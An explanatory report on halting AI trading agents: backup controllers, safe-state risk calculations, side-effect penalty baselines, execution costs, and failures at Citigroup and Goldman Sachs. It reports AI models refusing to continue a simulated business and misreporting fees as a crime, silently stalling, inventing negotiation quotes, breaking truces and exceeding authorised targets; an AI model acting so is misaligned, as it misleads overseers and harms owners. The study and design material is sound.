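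The backup controller can't always tell immediately what the agent has done. If the broker has no record of an order, the order may still be in transit. A cancellation request can even reach the broker before the order it is meant to cancel. The backup should check again after the longest plausible delay, or the order should carry an expiry time after which the broker must reject it. Until then, the account's state is unknown, and the backup should treat the missing order as executed whenever that would increase the risk.

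### Reversing a trade at a new price

Database engineers use a method called a saga for transactions with several steps. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ that reverses its effect. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order. A travel website might book a flight and a hotel, find that no rental car is available, and cancel the hotel and the flight. Any cancellation fees are known in advance.

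For the oil trade, T₁ buys 200 shares of A and C₁ sells them again. But the sale takes place at the current price:

result of the reversal = 200 × (current price − $50) − fees

Reversing the trade costs $100 plus fees if the price has slipped to $49.50, or $1,000 plus fees if it has dropped to $45. Compensation returns the share count to zero but doesn't restore the cash. The price could have risen instead, but whatever interrupted the trade may also have moved the market, so a developer shouldn't assume that gains and losses will balance.

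A saga also assumes that every compensating step will eventually succeed. But a sale needs a buyer, and a confirmed blockchain transfer such as Lobstar Wilde's can't be reversed. Exchanges can annul clearly erroneous trades, which restores the old price, but only under narrow rules. The firm also can't compensate everyone its trades affected. The SEC notes that Knight's orders moved prices, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

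### Software that only ever crashes

Crash-only software has no separate shutdown routine. It always stops abruptly and runs its crash recovery every time it starts, so it has to save every important change as it happens. Each start also tests the recovery code, so engineers don't have to wait for an emergency to find out whether it works.

A good design for an order gateway is to fetch all positions and open orders from the broker on each start and build its record from them. Lobstar Wilde restarted without this step.

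Still, a clean restart only recovers the program's last saved state. A saved document will be the same a week later, but a $20,000 position may be worth $17,000 by then. The program may also start with the wrong data. In October 2011, ten months before its larger accident, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. One trading desk was still using the test data on Monday morning, and its automated price quotes lost the firm nearly $7.5 million.

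### A safe state with numbers in it

To check whether a halted account is in a safe state, its owner has to choose three numbers. The state is then safe for a horizon T, a loss L and a probability a if, with only the default rules running, the chance of losing more than L before T is at most a:

P(largest loss before T > L) ≤ a

The default rules are everything that acts on the account without the agent, including the broker's margin rules, the expiry of orders and options, any stop-loss order at the exchange, and any backup controller. The formula uses the largest loss during the period rather than the loss at the end, because a temporary fall can trigger a forced sale.

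Take the leveraged account with 400 shares at $50 and a $10,000 loan. Its agent halts at 3 p.m. on a Friday, an hour before the market closes. The owner is willing to accept a 1% chance of losing more than $1,000, which would happen if the price fell below $47.50. Suppose the stock typically moves 2% in a full day and its returns follow the same heavy-tailed t distribution that made the five-sigma rule trip so often. The chance that the price falls by more than k sigmas at some point before T is then at most about

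1 − (2/π) × (arctan k + k / (1 + k²))

This is twice the chance of ending the period below the limit. The doubling accounts for prices that cross the limit and recover.

| Horizon | Typical move | Sigmas to a $1,000 loss | Chance of a larger loss | Safe at 1%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour, until Friday's close | 2% / √6.5 ≈ 0.8% | 6.4 | 0.16% | Yes |
| The weekend, until 3 p.m. on Monday | 2% | 2.5 | 2.3% | No |

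The account holds the same shares and owes the same debt in both rows. Its risk grows over time, unlike the decay heat in a reactor. To pass for the weekend, the account could hold at most about 295 shares, so something would have to sell about 105 shares before the close, and that sale has its own cost.

The default rules can also work for one horizon and not the other. A stop-loss order at $48 would probably limit the loss during Friday's last hour to a little over $800. The stock doesn't trade over the weekend, though, and if it opens at $46 on Monday, the order sells at around that price for a loss of about $1,600.

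All these figures depend on the estimate of a typical move, which is least reliable when an agent has halted because the market looks abnormal. If the typical daily move doubles to 4%, the chance for the single hour rises to about 1.2%, and the account is no longer safe even until Friday's close. A cautious developer would calculate these figures using volatility from a past crisis as well as from the last few months.

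The definition also doesn't limit how large a loss can be once it exceeds L. Two accounts might each have a 1% chance of losing more than $1,000, but in that case one holds shares and would probably lose $1,500, while the other has sold options and could lose $15,000. The owner can add a second condition, such as at most a 0.1% chance of losing more than $5,000. T also has to be at least as long as it takes for someone to intervene, so an hour is too short if no one will look at the account until Monday.

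### When doing nothing does harm

AI safety researchers have met a more general version of this problem. To limit an AI system's side effects, they need to compare its behaviour with a baseline, and the obvious one is a world in which the system does nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the penalty's weight. One way to calculate R is to take a huge number of unrelated facts, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The system then compares their probabilities if it was switched on with their probabilities if it never was. The paper acknowledges that inaction has consequences too, and warns that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact.

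Halting a trading agent can't return it to the state it would be in if it had never been switched on, and the difference grows with each trade. Knight would have had no unwanted positions if it had never switched on its faulty code, but when it switched the code off after 45 minutes, it was left with $6.65 billion of them.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several baselines. In its setup, the agent loses reward at each step according to how far the world is from the baseline. Inaction means an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

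One baseline for penalizing change is the state of the world when the agent started. This can give the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt that was carrying it to a hungry customer. A trading agent with a similar penalty might respond to a general fall in the market by taking larger risks to get back to its starting balance.

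Another baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. Using this baseline led some agents to undo their own work. They earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it could fall and break, then put it back because it would have broken if they had done nothing. A trading agent that has to buy euros for a bill due on Friday might buy them, collect its reward, and sell them again.

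Krakovna and colleagues therefore favour a stepwise baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty for each change applies only once, so the agent has no reason to reverse the change later. To catch delayed effects, the method simulates what would follow the agent's action and what would follow doing nothing, assuming no further action in either case. This is close to the test for a safe state, which asks what will happen to the account under the default rules once the agent is off. With suitable measures of change, the stepwise baseline avoided all the unwanted behaviours in the main tests. Those tests used a simple learning program on small grids, so they show that such incentives can arise but not how often they would arise in a trading agent.

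The stepwise baseline has a weakness that matters for accounts with debts. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would crash the car and spill the coffee in it, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Similarly, if an account is close to a margin call and inaction would lead to a forced sale of everything, a reckless trade can look harmless by comparison.

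They suggest a better baseline for the car, such as following the road, but say that this is hard to define for tasks in general. It is easier for a single account, because the developer can write down what the backup controller should do with each kind of position. "Stop" would then mean switching to those rules, and doing nothing would be acceptable only for accounts that pass the test without them.

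### MakerDAO's designed ending

MakerDAO, now called Sky, developed a lending program on a blockchain in which borrowers locked up cryptocurrency in so-called vaults and received Dai, a token intended to be worth one dollar. Its developers also decided in advance how the program would end. MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* sets out nine steps, which can be condensed into five:

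1. The program blocks new vaults and freezes several other functions, including the payment of interest on savings.
2. It takes a final price for each type of collateral from its price feeds.
3. It uses that price to cancel each vault's debt against its collateral. The owner can withdraw whatever is left over.
4. During a waiting period, the remaining auctions of collateral finish or someone cancels them. The program then calculates how much collateral each Dai can claim.
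5. Holders hand in their Dai and receive their share.

Suppose there are only two vaults, each with a debt of 100 Dai. At the final prices, the first contains $150 of collateral and the second $80. The owner of the first vault takes back $50. That leaves $180 for the holders of 200 Dai, or 90 cents per Dai. MakerDAO favours vault owners so that they have a reason to keep enough collateral in their vaults even when a shutdown seems likely.

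Every holder gets the same share no matter when they claim it, which removes the reason to rush. In ordinary markets, by contrast, the first to sell in a crisis usually gets the best price. A firm whose agent manages money for several customers could adopt a similar rule, so a customer who reacts an hour later doesn't get less.

However, the final price fixes only how much cryptocurrency each Dai can claim, not what that cryptocurrency will be worth when it is claimed. If its value falls by 20% during the waiting period, the 90 cents become 72. An error like Moonwell's, which priced a $2,200 token at $1.12, would also do lasting damage if the program took it as a final price. MakerDAO's *Cage Keeper*, the documentation for a program that helps with a shutdown, says that the shutdown process also depends on action by vault owners, Dai holders and others.

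Starting a shutdown was difficult too. To start one without a formal vote, holders of MakerDAO's voting token had to deposit 50,000 tokens in a special module, which destroyed the tokens. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* warns that a group that deposits too few could lose its tokens without triggering a shutdown. The page now marks the module as deprecated.

MakerDAO's program controls both the debts and the collateral, so it can settle them against each other at a price it has fixed. An ordinary trading agent couldn't copy this central step, because it has to find a buyer for its shares and its software can't make the buyer pay an earlier price.

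### A model that tried to close its business

A simulated shop is useful for studying what happens when no one has designed an ending. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run vending machines, points out that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long after it makes them. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The models had to order goods by e-mail, have a helper program stock the machine, and set prices. Each model attempted the task five times.

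Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, but its shortest run went badly. The model assumed that its goods had arrived when they were still on the way, and mistook the resulting errors for a system failure. It also assumed that the simulation would end after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. It sent notices that the business was closing, but none of the tools that Backlund and Petersson list could close it. The fee continued, and the model reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the framework prompted it to continue, it refused, saying that the business no longer existed.

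At one point, the model put the "theft" at $24, with $476 remaining. Its position was quite safe, because the fee was the only thing reducing the balance and would have taken 50 days to use up $100. The model could have waited for the delivery and checked the stock again, as Backlund and Petersson note. Its announcement changed nothing in the simulated world, and customers still had nothing to buy.

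In another run, the model o3-mini stopped without reporting it. For about 1,300 messages, it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the framework couldn't execute. A heartbeat timer that checked only for output would have found nothing wrong, because the model was still producing text.

Newer models keep a business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the benchmark that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, in a contest among three recent models, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

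Many concerns now are about how the models earn money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals. The trend is mixed. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, found that the model behaved better than earlier Claude models but scored lower. Two weeks later, in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company called the next model a step back.

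These results don't tell us whether a newer model would close a failing business properly, because the benchmark rewards making money, not an orderly exit. The nearest evidence comes from a test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and the test was modelled on a computer break-in, not on trading.

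A developer can avoid the situation that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in without settling what "stopped" means. The agent can have a stop tool that ends its authority, hands the account to the backup controller and alerts the owner. The tool's reply should list what remains, including open orders, positions, debts and daily fees, so that the agent doesn't mistake the next charge for a crime.

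## Should a halted agent keep its positions or sell them?

When an agent halts, the backup controller needs a rule for the positions it takes over. It can keep them, sell some or all of them, or offset them with another trade. The choice depends mainly on how large each position is relative to its market, how long it will be before a person can respond, and whether the account has debts.

### The case for each choice

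The best argument for holding is that a fault in the agent is usually no reason to expect its shares to fall. An outage at the model's provider, for example, doesn't change what the shares are worth. Selling them incurs a trading cost, and an owner who still wants the shares incurs another to buy them back. If the agent was halted by a false alarm, all of that money is wasted. Holding also works when the backup has no connection, no reliable price and no buyer.

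Flattening, or closing all positions, makes most sense when nobody chose the positions. Knight Capital, for example, had no investment case for the $6.65 billion of shares that its faulty program accumulated. Cash needs no monitoring and can't cause a margin call, so it meets the test for a safe state over any horizon, and the owner can repair the agent without hurrying.

A hedge is a position that tends to gain when another one loses. The backup could keep the shares and short a stock index future, which is usually much cheaper to trade than a single stock. But this protects only against falls in the whole market. If the stock has a correlation of 0.6 with the index, the best index hedge reduces the typical move by 20%, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The hedge is also a new position with its own margin calls. Buying a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, avoids the margin calls, but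 puts cost most when markets are already falling.

Selling gradually gives buyers time to arrive, while the unsold shares remain at risk. How much this helps depends on what the sale costs.

### Selling $10 million of stock

Suppose a firm's agent halts while it holds $10 million of one company's shares. The price typically moves 3% a day, and investors trade $50 million of the stock daily. The square-root rule for market impact can be written as

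impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, and Y is a coefficient. With a coefficient of one, the impact is

3% × √(10 / 50) ≈ 1.34%, or about $134,000

The square root itself has strong support. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) used eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The average exponent across about 2,300 samples of liquid stocks was 0.489, and simulated data with a true exponent of exactly 0.5 gave the same average.

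The coefficient is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa's averages were 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders. For Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. These coefficients would put the firm's cost anywhere from $46,000 to $201,000. The coefficients aren't fully comparable, because studies define volatility differently.

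The $134,000 may also be too high or too low for other reasons. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) measures impact from just before the first piece of an order to just after the last, but a seller gets better prices for the early pieces. If the price falls with the square root of the amount sold so far, the average loss is two-thirds of the final move, or about $89,000. The order is also 20% of the day's volume, which is outside the range of about 0.1% to 10% where *Co-impact* (2018) finds that the law holds relatively well.

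Holding has no expected cost if the price has zero drift, meaning that its expected change is zero. The risk is another matter. Over one of the day's 6.5 trading hours, the typical move is 3% / √6.5, or about 1.18%. With normally distributed returns, the firm has a 1% chance of losing more than

2.33 × 1.18% × $10 million ≈ $274,000

The heavy-tailed distribution from the five-sigma example raises this figure only to about $308,000. It has a larger effect on rarer losses, nearly doubling the one-in-a-thousand loss from $364,000 to $694,000.

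By this measure, holding for an hour looks attractive, because the hour's loss has only about a 13% chance of exceeding the $134,000 cost of selling. But holding avoids that cost only if the owner then wants to keep the shares. An owner who sells them an hour later has taken the risk of that hour's loss and still has to pay the cost of selling.

The backup also can't sell everything at once. Only $7.7 million of this stock trades in an average hour, so a $10 million sale would need more than an hour's normal volume. The square-root rule describes orders that traders split into many pieces, and a realistic sale would take most of a day.

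### The Almgren-Chriss trade-off

The standard way to choose a selling speed comes from Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. A seller who goes quickly pays more in market impact, and one who goes slowly bears more price risk. They choose the schedule x, a list of how many shares remain at each time, that minimizes

E(x) + λV(x)

E is the expected cost of selling and V is the variance of that cost. The seller sets λ, the dollars of expected cost worth paying to remove one squared dollar of variance. At λ = 0, the best schedule is to sell at an even pace over the available time. As λ grows, more of the selling should happen at the start.

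An even sale has a third of the variance of holding the whole position for the same time, so its typical price risk is 1/√3, or 58%, as large. Applied to the firm's shares, with a coefficient of one, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Expected cost | Price loss with a 1% chance of something worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold for one hour | $0 | $274,000 |
| Hold for one day | $0 | $698,000 |
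| Hold for five days | $0 | $1.56 million |
| Sell everything evenly over one day | $134,000 | $403,000 |
| Sell $3 million evenly over one day and keep the rest | $22,000 | $596,000 |

Almgren and Chriss assume that the trader has already decided to sell, but their objective can also compare selling with holding. Lower scores are better, and λ sets how heavily risk counts. With λ at one millionth per dollar, a value they use in an illustration, holding for a day scores $90,000 and selling over the day scores $164,000, so holding is better. With λ at three millionths per dollar, holding scores $270,000 and selling scores $224,000, so selling is better. The owner has to choose λ in advance because it reflects their tolerance for risk, which can't be calculated.

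They also suggest judging a schedule by its value at risk, the loss it should exceed only, say, 1% of the time. This is $698,000 for a day of holding and $134,000 + $403,000 = $537,000 for a day of selling. An owner who uses this measure would sell, even though holding costs less on average.

In their model, a sale without a deadline has a natural time scale, which they call its half-life:

θ ≈ √(η / (λσ²))

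Here η measures how steeply the cost rises with the speed of selling. Despite its name, θ is the time in which the position shrinks to about 37% of its starting size. If volatility doubles, the best schedule sells twice as fast. In a crisis, however, buyers also tend to withdraw, which raises η. If η quadruples while volatility doubles, the best speed doesn't change.

If price changes are independent of one another, the best selling schedule is fixed at the start, so a backup controller can be a simple program that stores the schedule and follows it. The schedule can still go wrong after an unexpected event. Almgren and Chriss advise traders to watch for such events and react, which a halted agent can't do. They also suggest raising the assumed volatility to allow roughly for these events.

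The model's weakest assumption, which its developers call doubtful, is that impact per share grows in proportion to selling speed. *The "double" square-root law* reports that impact doesn't depend on how long an order takes. If that is right, slowing the sale within the day saves much less than the model predicts. Selling fewer shares still saves money, because the total cost grows with the order's size to the power of 1.5. Selling 30% of the position costs about 16% as much as selling all of it.

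### How a loan changes the answer

Suppose the firm borrowed $6.5 million to buy the shares, so its own stake is $3.5 million. The cost of selling rises from 1.3% to 3.8% when measured against that stake, and the one-hour loss rises from 2.7% to 7.8%. Both grow by the same factor, so the increase alone is no reason to switch from holding to selling.

The margin call does give a reason. If the broker requires a stake of at least 30%, the position must stay above

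$6.5 million / 0.7 ≈ $9.29 million

A 7.1% fall would breach this limit. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of such a fall is negligible within an hour, about 1.7% within a day and 29% within five trading days. A forced sale also tends to come at a bad time. If volatility has doubled by then, selling the remaining $9.29 million of shares costs about $240,000, and the firm misses any recovery in the price.

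Selling $3 million of shares early and repaying part of the loan costs about $22,000. It leaves $7 million of shares and $3.5 million of debt, so a margin call comes only if the shares fall by almost 29%. For a leveraged account that may wait several days, this is much better than holding everything or selling everything.

All these figures assume the firm is the only seller. *Co-impact* finds that orders executed together move the price roughly as much as one larger order would. If four firms each sell $10 million of this stock on the same day, the square-root rule gives a cost of about $268,000 each, double the cost of selling alone. This estimate is very uncertain because the combined sales are 80% of daily volume. Agents that share models, news and limits are especially likely to sell together.

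### Fifteen designs and seven code releases

Wang and Saxena provide the most direct evidence of what such agents might do. They rated each of the 15 academic designs in their review on whether it can foresee a crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover. They gave no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings, partial credit in 21 and full credit in none. No paper described a halt that works without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most popular design, took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

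Nine of the 75 security ratings were full credit, each time because the design lacked the feature that an attacker would use. A control was counted as missing if the paper didn't describe it, so a running system might still have it.

They therefore also audited the code of the seven designs that have an official release. None of the releases enforces a stop-loss, position limit or loss limit outside the model. Two run code written by the model directly on the user's computer, without a sandbox. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that are missing from its code.

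For the audit, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examined each release three times and reached the same rating in 56 of 63 cases. It had seen the ratings of the papers, which may have influenced it. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so the missing limits can't yet cause losses. They become dangerous when someone connects the code to an account and assumes the limits are there.

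### What three models do with a headline

Wang and Saxena then gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position of 300 shares and asked for one order. They varied the recent price change, the stock and whether the position had already lost 3%. Half the cases included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

With the headline, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case. All three nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen by 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

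Real hoaxes divided the models more, except for the Emulex press release, on which all three sold. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions on a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon and on a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on these two items, usually because the news was unconfirmed.

Gemini's response to the tweet suggests that a model can pass such a test from memory. Gemini sold in 28% of decisions when it saw the original wording, which named Barack Obama, and it usually identified the hack or called the item a hoax. It sold in 96% when Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President". A developer should test an agent with invented headlines as well as famous ones.

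### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena tested how these decisions affect a price by simulating a market for one stock with a true value of $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each agent manages 300 shares, decides once every 240 seconds and copies the decisions the researchers measured for one of the models.

The market faced three shocks, which were the fake headline, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and another that sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The 220,000-share sale was the largest shock and caused prices to fall about as much as in the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices dropped by about 9% and recovered within the hour.

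The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions:

| Setting | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | 2010-sized crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| A second source must confirm news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
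| Freeze and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze stops new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. The limits cap each position at 300 shares and halt any agent that has lost 3% of a full position. Both are fixed rules that don't call the language model. The exchanges' own trading pause never started in the main runs.

The 17.3% figure depends heavily on the model. With 400 Gemini agents the same crash reached 10.8%, and with Luna it stayed at 9.2%, because Luna doesn't sell on price alone. Faster decisions deepened the crash, which reached 35.9% when DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds.

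The headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in every run with 300. The agents sold everything within one four-minute cycle, faster than the value traders could buy. Giving each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes raised the number of agents needed to cause such a fall. With 400 agents it happened in only 13% of runs, but with 600 it still happened in 97%.

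The freeze also causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. These false alarms would be expensive if a halt also sold every position.

### Stop-losses that sell

The most directly relevant result comes from Wang and Saxena, who replaced a rule that halted an agent after a 3% loss with a stop-loss that sold its position. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered still more. Wang and Saxena advise developers to make a breached limit halt the agent without selling its position.

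The simulation probably exaggerates the size of the collapse. Its price impact grows in direct proportion to the number of shares sold, by at least $0.0004 per share. If 400 agents sell 300 shares each in the same second, the price falls by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48, before counting the effect of buyers withdrawing. Under a square-root rule, impact would grow more slowly with size. Real investors also bought at different prices, which spreads out their stop-losses.

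The market is also built to recover, because its value traders know that the stock is worth $100 and keep buying below that price. An agent that waits therefore usually gets its money back within the hour. The setup has one stock, very simple agents and apparently no borrowing. Wang and Saxena varied many of the settings and still found that the freeze and limits kept price falls close to what they were without agents, but they always assumed that the value traders know what the stock is worth. The study supports halting when many similar, debt-free accounts face a false alarm or a brief crash, but it is much weaker evidence about other cases.

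### October 1987 and August 2007

Forced and automatic selling has deepened crashes. In 1987, American funds with roughly $60 billion to $90 billion of shares used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells stock index futures as prices fall and buys them back as prices rise. It was supposed to limit each fund's loss, much like a stop-loss spread over many small sales. Its designers assumed that there would be buyers near the last price.

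On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurance was one of several causes, and economists still disagree about how much it contributed. The funds that used it followed formulas that required more selling as prices fell, which gave other traders who knew this a reason to sell first. The Dow regained more than half of that day's loss within two days, but didn't return to its August peak until 1989. Unlike a fund without debts, a fund facing a margin call could not wait that long.

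In August 2007, many hedge funds were using computer models to buy some stocks and short others, and had borrowed heavily to enlarge the small expected profits. Between 7 and 9 August, many of them lost large amounts, but the trouble was hard to see from outside because the overall market moved much less. The leading explanation, from the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, is that at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash for losses elsewhere. This moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of them then had to sell too.

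Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type. Without borrowing, it lost just under 7% over the three days and gained almost 6% on the fourth. A fund that had borrowed to multiply these returns by five would have lost roughly 30% by the third evening. If it had then sold everything to satisfy its lenders, it would have missed the rebound. The funds' hedges offered little protection, because other funds were closing both sides of the same trades.

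### A bank run among language models

Holding during a crisis is easier when others hold too. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested whether language models can coordinate on holding. In one game, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank can survive if enough of them stay, but withdrawals force it to sell assets at a discount. In another, eight lenders decide whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose assets pay out only later.

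The study ran each game five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 77% of runs and the borrower in 83%, although nobody had told the models to cause trouble. Each withdrawal protected one depositor and left less for the rest. With four of the seven models, the bank failed in every run.

When depositors could form a coalition whose members made a binding promise to leave their money in, the bank's failure rate fell to 26%. Paying depositors to stay also helped, but less. In the lending game, unpaid agreements arranged by the borrower worked best. Promises worked when many participants made them early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

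The failure rates don't estimate how often a real bank would fail, because Fu and colleagues set up the games so that the outcome would depend on the players' choices, and every player in a run used the same model. But the incentive to sell first is realistic. An owner with 400 shares has almost no effect on the price and may do better by selling before everyone else, even if all owners would do better by holding. A rule that halts agents without selling their positions may need a broker to enforce it, as the games enforced the promises.

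### A halt with a loan in place

The advice to halt without selling can fail for a leveraged account, because the broker can still sell the positions after the agent halts. The firm with a $6.5 million loan gets a margin call after a 7.1% fall, and the simulated 2010-sized crash reaches 9.2% even with no agents in the market. The price recovers within minutes, but some brokers and many cryptocurrency exchanges sell automatically as soon as an account breaches its limit. Those sales would then have the same effect as the stop-losses that caused the collapses.

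The firm could prepare by keeping cash that the broker can take without asking. After a fall of 17.3%, its shares would be worth $8.27 million and could support only $5.79 million of debt, so it would need about $711,000 in cash. Alternatively, the gateway could limit how much the agent can borrow.

If neither safeguard exists, what the backup should do depends on why the agent halted. After a software fault in a calm market, it can sell $3 million of shares over the day, as in the earlier calculation. In a crash, the same sale costs more and pushes the price down further, but waiting may lead to a larger forced sale. An owner can reasonably choose the partial sale in advance, even though every other leveraged account has the same reason to sell.

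### A fall that lasts

Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news, in which the stock's value drops by 8% and stays there. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the freeze and limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Wang and Saxena conclude that a halt doesn't trap investors in a falling stock.

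If the firm's shares suddenly drop by 8% before anyone can trade, the firm has lost $800,000 whatever the backup does next, and selling adds a cost of about $134,000.

Selling can lose less than holding when the price falls slowly. Suppose the same 8% loss is spread evenly over five trading days. If the backup sells evenly during the first day, it loses about $80,000 to the falling price and $134,000 to market impact, or $214,000 in total. Holding loses the full $800,000. The simulation is a poor test of this case because its value traders know the new value and quickly move the price there.

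On average, selling everything pays only if the expected further fall is larger than the 1.34% cost of the sale. A backup controller has no good way to forecast such a fall, and it has just replaced the agent that might have tried. If the owner chose the position and it carries no debt, it makes sense to hold it for a fixed time while someone investigates. The owner should decide beforehand what happens if nobody responds by then. A sensible default is to sell slowly on a stored schedule, because the account may stay unattended for a long time.

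## What goes wrong with the stop mechanisms themselves?

A plan for handling the positions is useful only if the mechanism that starts it works. A stop mechanism can fail to act when there is real danger, act when nothing is wrong, or act correctly until someone overrides it. Citigroup had a failure to act and an override on the same morning.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

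The trader checked the size in a box that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead. The box displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to the basket:

| Control | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
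| Hard blocks, which a trader can't override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Soft warnings, which a trader can override | 0 | $0 |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader after 14 minutes | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The remaining $1.4 billion was sold. Automatic controls had stopped about 94% of the basket, but the sales were still 24 times what the trader intended to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

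A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the firm's financial soundness, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The trader overrode the rest with one click, without reading the full list. Another box then showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

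Other controls were missing or ineffective. Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on a basket's total value, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. London had a soft limit of $100 million, but it couldn't display the basket's value without market data. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and no one had reviewed it since.

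Human monitoring didn't help either. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and its replacement didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. As the shares sold, the replacement team was calling trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the basket.

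An order gateway for an AI agent should treat a missing price as a failed check rather than fill in a default. It should also check total exposure across orders, because Citigroup's hard limit of $2 billion per order would have allowed 349 orders totaling $698 billion. A warning that a language model may dismiss is only a soft block.

Citigroup later added a hard limit of $4 billion per basket in London. That limit would have stopped this basket, but not a $2.9 billion basket that was 50 times too large.

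### Lifting the blocks at Goldman Sachs

On 20 August 2013, a Goldman Sachs employee lifted several automatic blocks that had stopped erroneous orders from leaving the bank. The blocks cut off outgoing orders when the rate of messages exceeded a limit. A configuration error had turned tentative offers for options, which should have stayed inside the bank until they matched a customer's order, into live orders at $1 each. According to the SEC (2015), the bank sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour.

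The employee thought he had the authority to lift the blocks, and no one objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). His unit was responsible for monitoring the trading systems, but ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that nobody had told it about a new system installed the day before. SEC Actions' legal summary, *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, reports that staff were still lifting blocks two minutes after the market opened, although the bank had already begun to cancel the orders.

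The bank could have lost $500 million but lost only about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. An agent's owner can't count on that happening, especially if the agent trades on a blockchain.

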